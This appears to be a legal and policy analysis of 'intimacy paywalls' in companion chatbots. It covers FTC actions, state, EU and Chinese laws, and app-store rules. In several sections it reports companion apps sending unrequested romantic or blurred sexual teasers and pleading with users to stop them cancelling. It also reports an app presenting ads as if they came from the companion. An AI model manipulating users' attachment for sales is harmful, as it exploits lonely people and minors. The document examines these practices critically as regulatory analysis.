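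### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, with particular attention to children and teenagers. Mondaq lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The list does not include Luka, Chai (the company behind the Chai app) or MiniMax (the company behind Talkie).

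According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, the FTC ordered each company to explain how it makes money from users' interactions, produces replies, and designs and approves characters. Together, the answers could show whether a company's revenue goals influenced its characters, which outsiders can usually only infer.

The inquiry is a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act and has no specific law enforcement purpose. Companies must answer, but they can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel an order, and the FTC can go to court if they refuse to answer (DLA Piper, 2025). The FTC does not use the answers themselves for law enforcement, but such a study can influence which cases it brings later. Receiving an order is therefore not evidence that a company did anything wrong.

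Any report may also be less specific than the companies' answers. In a letter accompanying the orders, the FTC (2025) said that it would publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymized form. Readers might learn, for example, that some companies test how romantic characters affect subscriptions, but not which companies.

In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a post that first appeared on the FTC's business blog, Atleson, an attorney in the agency's advertising division, advises companies not to manipulate people through their attachment to a chatbot, "such as by inducing people to pay for more services". Atleson adds that a chatbot should not plead with customers who try to cancel. The post shows that the FTC had noticed the practice, but it is one staff member's advice and does not settle what the law forbids.

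### Selling subscriptions with fake messages

In the case against Sendit, the government alleges that a company used false romantic interest to sell something. Users post a question on social media, and their contacts answer anonymously through the app. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes how some of these messages led to a payment:

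1. The company sends a provocative message, sometimes a sexual or romantic one, that appears to come from one of the user's contacts.
2. A button below the message asks "who sent it?".
3. Tapping the button opens a screen that promises hints about the sender to members.
4. A further screen has a large "unlock all" button, with the price underneath in small, faint type.

Membership cost $8.99 or $9.99 a week, or about $470 to $520 a year, and renewed automatically. According to the complaint, subscribers then received hints that were vague or entirely made up. If a real contact had sent the message, the company sometimes charged another fee to reveal the name.

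The suit relies on three laws. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) requires companies to clearly disclose the terms of subscriptions that renew automatically. The third law protects the data of children under 13, and the complaint alleges that more than 116,000 Sendit users gave an age under 13 in 2022. The complaint's claims remain allegations unless a court finds them proven or the company admits them.

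The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney had already brought a similar case against NGL, another anonymous messaging app, with the FTC's *NGL Complaint* (2024). According to PogoWasRight's summary, they alleged that NGL itself sent users messages, such as one about a friend hiding something, to persuade them to buy a subscription to find out who the sender was.

Dating services have faced related complaints for years. Millar mentions allegations that they used "fake" love interest ads to attract users. In its case against Match.com, the FTC alleged that messages from fraudulent accounts led people to buy subscriptions. According to Inside Privacy, 90% of the accounts in question turned out to be fraudulent. Match Group settled for $14 million in August 2025. The settlement did not establish that the allegation was true, and it also covered other matters. National Law Review emphasizes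 its implications for companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel.

| App | What the user allegedly believed | What a subscription offered | Who wrote the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendit | A contact had sent a provocative message | The sender's identity | Often the company |
| NGL | A friend had sent an anonymous message | Hints about the sender | Often the company |
| Match.com | Another member was interested | Access to the message | Mostly fraudsters |
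| Replika, according to the complaint | The companion had sent a romantic picture | The unblurred picture | The app |

Match could argue that it was not responsible for what other people wrote, and US law broadly protects online platforms from claims over their users' messages. Luka would find that argument harder to make because its own software produces what a Replika companion says, which makes Replika closer to Sendit than to Match in this respect.

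### Does the theory fit a chatbot that users know is artificial?

A practice is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. In all three US cases, people allegedly believed a real person was interested in them or had written to them. Replika users know the message comes from an app, so the government would have to identify something else they got wrong.

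The best candidate for a similar complaint is what the payment buys. If Replika's "spicy selfies" came from a database of illustrations, as one user in a Vice report concluded, customers who bought them were misled much like the Sendit subscribers who paid for a name and received an invented hint. A regulator could check by asking for the image files and the rules for choosing among them.

Users may also misunderstand why a message arrived. Suppose an app sends "I took this just for you" to every free account after the 20th message. An adult knows that software wrote it but may still think the picture responds to the conversation and draws on the companion's memory of them. That belief is reasonable, because companion apps advertise memory and personalization, and it could affect whether they pay. No known ruling has tested this argument. A company could reply that the phrase is fiction,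 like a line in a romance novel, and that nobody pays $70 because they take it literally.

Third, the user may not recognize the message as advertising. Atleson advises companies to make clear which parts of a chatbot's output are paid content. This mainly concerns advertisements placed in the chat, but the same reasoning applies to a company's own offers. EVA AI Girlfriend, which presented ads for its premium plan as if they came from the companion, would be a better test of this argument than Replika.

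The weakest claim seems to be that the companion's affection was false. A user could easily prove that the chatbot did not miss them, but a court would probably expect an adult to know that already. The claim would be stronger if the user were a child or the chatbot said it was human.

The FTC Act also forbids unfair practices, even when they don't mislead anyone. The government must show that a practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In some ways this fits an intimacy paywall better than deception does, since the usual objection is that the paywall puts pressure on a lonely person who knows they are talking to a chatbot. But an adult can usually close the chat, many buyers are satisfied, and nobody has measured how many regret paying.

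ROSCA avoids most of these difficulties because a violation depends on whether the company disclosed the subscription's terms before charging, not on the user's feelings about the companion. It therefore would not stop an intimacy paywall with a clearly stated price.

The Sendit, NGL and Italian cases all involve children, and protecting them is the stated purpose of the FTC's inquiry. Regulators would probably find it easiest to bring a case against companion apps over minors, because they could point to weak age checks or a teaser that a 15-year-old received. For a case about adults, they would need the company's internal records, especially the rule that triggers each upgrade message and any experiment comparing an offer from the companion with the same offer on a settings page.

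## Which laws and app-store rules reach the practice

After some ordinary talk, a companion app might send a free user who chose the friendship setting a blurred but recognizable picture of someone in underwear, captioned "I took this for you". The user never asked for it, and tapping it opens a subscription screen with the price. If the user is an adult whose age the company has checked, none of the main state chatbot laws in the United States forbids this. If the user is 15, several states will forbid it from January 2027, mainly because it is a romantic advance. The clauses on selling in those states' laws may not apply.

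### American state laws

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states with laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. These are the ones with the most bearing on the example:

| Law | Users it protects | Most relevant requirement | Who can sue | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Everyone, with extra duties toward known minors | Notice that the chatbot is AI if users might think it human; measures against sexually explicit images for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation | January 1, 2026 |
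| California SB 1119 | Under-18s, and everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Measures against simulated romance and some requests for purchases | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | July 1, 2027, for the child protections |
| New York Article 47 | Everyone | A protocol for suicidal users; reminders that the companion is AI | Attorney general | November 5, 2025 |
| New York Article 48 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No emotional appeals, claims of a personal relationship or sexually explicit output | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
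| Connecticut SB 5, on subscriptions | Everyone | Written terms, and the customer's written acceptance, before any charge | Attorney general | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5, on minors | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are under 18 | Measures against romantic or sexual interaction and some requests for purchases | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Measures against romantic bonds and some requests for purchases | Injured individuals and the attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
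| Oregon SB 1546 | Everyone, with extra duties toward likely minors | Notice that the companion is AI; limits on content and engagement for minors | Injured individuals | January 1, 2027 |

The laws also cover different chatbots. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) explains that California and Washington cover any chatbot able to sustain a human-like relationship, which may include general assistants. Oregon covers only systems designed to act like companions, for example by remembering users and asking unprompted emotional questions, and New York's Article 47 is similar. Article 48 covers almost any consumer chatbot, because it applies to generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language.

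### The adult user

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not help the adult in the example. It has no clause on sales, and although it requires a company to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human, this user already knows it is artificial.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 243 went further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243* describes a version that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving any user rewards at unpredictable times. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* describes one that also covered encouraging more engagement. A free picture sent at random is arguably an unpredictable reward, though a blurred one is closer to an advertisement. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the final law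 contains neither clause.

Connecticut's subscription rule applies to adults. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires a written notice with enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy. The notice must cover any limits on quantity or quality, and whether the company has discretion to remove features. A companion app would have to tell customers how many images they get, which was not stated for some subscription tiers in the audit by Rauh and colleagues. The notice would also have been useful to people who bought Replika Pro just before Luka removed erotic roleplay. But the law still allows a company to use a blurred picture to sell a subscription, provided it gives the notice. The federal law on automatically renewing subscriptions has the same limitation.

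New York and California will indirectly protect some adults. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), a company may offer the banned features only to people whose age it has checked by an approved method. The caption "I took this for you" implies a personal relationship, so sending it to an adult whose age hasn't been checked would probably be unlawful. In California, companies will have to either determine users' ages or apply most of the state's child protections to everyone. In both states, a company can lawfully send the teaser to an adult who has passed the age check.

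### The 15-year-old user

SB 243 currently gives a 15-year-old little more protection than it gives an adult. Once a company knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing images of sexually explicit conduct. The law uses a federal definition that covers sexual acts and lewd displays of the genitals, so it probably doesn't cover a blurred picture of someone in underwear.

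California's newer law, SB 1119, addresses the problem much more directly, but it may leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. The governor approved it on September 10, 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It deletes SB 243's clause on minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws, but the replacement protections don't start until July 1. Read literally, neither set will be in force between those dates unless another law fills the gap. One candidate was SB 300, a bill on sexually explicit chatbot content and manipulative engagement. It had cleared an Assembly committee in August, according to Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026).

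From July, companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". An app that routinely sends the blurred picture to a 15-year-old would almost certainly break that rule. Connecticut forbids romantic and erotic interaction with minors in similar terms. Washington's ban covers building romantic bonds, and the House version of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), also covers "suggestive dialogue".

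California, Connecticut and Washington also restrict requests for money. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists soliciting gifts and purchases among the techniques that Washington restricts. The clauses in all three states apply only when the chatbot or app presents the purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. A typical teaser offers something extra and does not threaten the friendship, so a company could argue that the blurred picture falls outside these clauses. The clauses better fit the BIMOBIMO quarrel, in which a user ran out of free messages while trying to win back her AI boyfriend, but the app would still have to link the payment to the reconciliation. If legislators extended this same wording to adults, most intimacy paywalls would remain lawful.

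SB 1119 also uses the term "dark pattern," but it bans dark patterns only in the safety features and parental controls it requires, so the ban might not cover a lopsided subscription screen.

The remedies for a violation vary by state. In California, a child can sue over financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000. Replika Pro costs $69.99 a year, so a child would need to buy 15 annual plans to exceed that threshold. Prosecutors have no minimum and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one. Washington lets individuals sue under its general consumer protection law, which requires an injury to business or property. A single unwanted subscription could qualify. New York's attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation, refunds, the company's profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

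Many 15-year-olds will say they are 18. Connecticut's law excuses a company that had reason to believe the user was an adult, and companies will probably cite the false birth date. New York's Article 48 rules out this defense because it accepts a user's own statement of age only from those who say they are minors. But a company does not break Article 48 if a teenager gets past a proper age check without its knowledge.

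These laws may also face federal opposition, because President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### European consumer law and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. The ban applies when four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
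2. These have the aim or effect of seriously impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle, because an unwanted $70 subscription is unlikely to meet it. A case might succeed if a dependent user had spent thousands. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and also requires significant harm. The 15-year-old's age would count as a vulnerability, but it is less clear that an adult's loneliness would. A company might also argue that a scripted teaser comes from ordinary software rather than an AI system.

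Mills reports that transparency rules under the same act now require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The rules change nothing for someone who installed the app to talk to a chatbot.

The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a better fit because it applies to selling of any kind and doesn't require significant harm. A practice is misleading if the company hides its commercial intent and this is likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they otherwise wouldn't. The EU's top court has held that entering a shop can be such a decision. By the same reasoning, tapping a picture that leads to a payment screen could be one, even if the user never buys. The strongest argument for the adult is that the caption presents a sales message as a personal one.

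The directive also forbids aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure. Undue influence would be hard to establish after one afternoon of chat but easier after a year, when the company controls access to someone's companion. If a practice foreseeably affects mainly a vulnerable group, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. If the companion wrote "subscribe to see me" to the 15-year-old, an outright ban on directly urging children to buy advertised products might also apply. National authorities enforce the directive, and consumers harmed by unfair practices have had a right to individual remedies since 2022. No authority appears to have tested these arguments on a companion app.

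The planned Digital Fairness Act could settle some of these questions. The European Commission consulted in 2025 on possible rules for dark patterns, addictive design and virtual currencies, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to apply to companion apps before 2028.

### China's rules on human-like AI

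China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, protect adults as well as children. According to the Associated Press, they ban content that could lead users into questionable decisions by manipulating their feelings. They also ban content that might trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. Companies must warn users against relying too much on their chatbots, and no service may have "replacing social interaction" as an objective.

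The clause on manipulated feelings could cover the blurred picture even when the user is an adult, because the companion's apparent desire leads to the purchase. Whether it does depends on what counts as a questionable decision. An official could regard any spending on an AI girlfriend as questionable, or only ruinous amounts.

The Associated Press does not report a general ban on adult romance, but the rule on objectives is a problem for any company that sells a substitute partner. Users lost companions they valued in the closures that followed. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rules will substantially derail the industry, because companies are working on alternatives. Many Chinese users suspect that the authorities have another motive, to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told the reporter that the authorities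 ban any app that gets women "too engaged to give birth in real life".

### Apple, Google and the removal of Talkie

On November 2, 2026, Apple announced that an app must carry an 18+ rating if it offers a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Tech Times UK reports that the rule applies even when romance is only one part of the app. Developers could start declaring such features on November 16, and all must do so by January 12, 2027.

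The rating doesn't help the adult in the example. It can help the 15-year-old if the phone has a child's account with working restrictions, but a teenager using a parent's account could still download the app. Replika's listing already carried an 18+ rating in June, so the new rule may not change who can download it.

Apple also depends on developers to describe their apps honestly. Rijo cites a Deepsee.io study of 4,346 companion apps, 60% of which had store ratings that made them available to minors. Of these, 1,058 were iPhone listings rated 4+, the level for apps with no objectionable content. Many of these apps may offer only friendship, but Rijo mentions a girlfriend app whose technical identifier belonged to a QR-code scanner.

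Google's age ratings appear looser than Apple's. Of 306 companion apps available in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple. Google Play's content policy bars apps intended to be sexually gratifying and requires generative AI apps to let users report offensive output. An app with a flirtatious companion and blurred underwear pictures could present itself as romance and stay within the policy. Neither store is known to have a rule against a chatbot making an advance just before a paid offer. Both show the price on a final payment screen, but users reach it only after the teaser has tempted them to buy.

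Apple removed Talkie from its store worldwide on November 25. Apple cited sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). Journalists had made the more serious allegation that the app's characters sent sexually inappropriate messages to children. Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, puts Talkie's audience at 11 million monthly users. Neither Apple's reason nor the allegation concerns payment, so the removal sets no precedent against intimacy paywalls.

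An app store can act much faster than a regulator. Italy's data protection authority took more than two years to fine Replika's maker, while Apple ended new iPhone downloads of Talkie in a day. But Apple explains its decisions less. Its new 18+ category allows for sexual content in companion apps, yet it removed Talkie for sexual content, so developers may struggle to tell what is permitted.

Apple and Google have a financial interest in these apps because they take a commission on each purchase. Based on Appfigures' estimate for sexual and romantic companion apps, the two companies together would have kept between $24 million and $49 million in the first half of 2026. That income gives them a reason to tolerate apps that sell well, but the amount is tiny for Apple, whose services bring in more than $100 billion a year, and a scandal involving children could easily cost more than the commissions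 bring in.

Talkie's removal is a weak test of whether commissions influence Apple, because the app earned most of its money from advertising, on which Apple takes no commission. A better test would be how Apple treats a popular app with high subscription sales and an aggressive teaser.

### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

A ban on sales prompts within intimate conversation is the proposal that most directly addresses the case of adult users. However, it is hard to define when a conversation is intimate, and an app that sells erotic roleplay also has to tell users the price when they ask for it. A workable rule could let the app make an offer only after the user has asked for the paid feature. California already has a similar exception for children, which allows chatbots to recommend products that a user explicitly requests.

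A rule against unrequested offers from the companion would restrict adults very little, because they could still buy the same content from a settings page. Companies might try to evade it by having the companion hint at a secret until the user asks. Regulators could then treat an offer as unrequested if the companion raised the subject first. United States courts generally give commercial offers less protection than fiction, so a rule about offers should be easier to defend than a ban on erotic chat.

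Making sexual content opt-in, as Luka could have done in 2023, would address unwanted advances whether or not the app is selling anything. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the setting creates a record of a user's sexual interests, but the company already holds the conversations, which reveal far more.

Displaying prices clearly is the least expensive remedy and the hardest to oppose. It would help people compare plans and avoid surprise renewals. It would do less to counter pressure from chatbots, because the experiments on goodbyes suggest that people can recognize a tactic and still respond to it.

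Age checks raise the most serious objections. People have good reason not to attach a passport to an account full of sexual conversations. New York tries to limit the risk by requiring at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. Companies must also delete the age data after the check, LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California relies partly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store passes to the app. This reveals less about the user but fails if a child borrows an adult's phone.

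In New York, a chatbot will not be allowed to imply a personal relationship with an adult who refuses an age check, or to use personal matters the adult shared more than 12 hours earlier. This rules out most of what companion apps sell. That is a lot for adults to give up for children's safety, so a convenient, anonymous check is essential. Even a perfect age check would change nothing for the adult in the example.

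The last objection is that strict rules will push companion services onto websites. Apple's rating doesn't apply there, and several "uncensored" services already had large web audiences in early 2024. Users who follow these services to the web may be worse off, because an app store gives customers one place to cancel subscriptions and request refunds, while an obscure website may offer no way to do either. State laws cover websites, but a small foreign operator may ignore them.

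This is a stronger argument against banning sexual content than against restricting how companies sell it. An adult who can still get erotic roleplay in a mainstream app has little reason to leave just because the app stops sending unrequested pictures. Enforcement would also be useful without reaching every website, because most of the money users spend on companions in the app stores goes to a few dozen apps.

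Regulators would still need a way to check what triggers each offer. SB 1119 provides for independent audits from 2029, but until 2032 it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Chai, which put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million in July, would be exempt. It would be simpler to require every company to log each offer, the message before it and the rule that triggered it. Regulators could then see whether the picture came first without reading a user's whole chat history.
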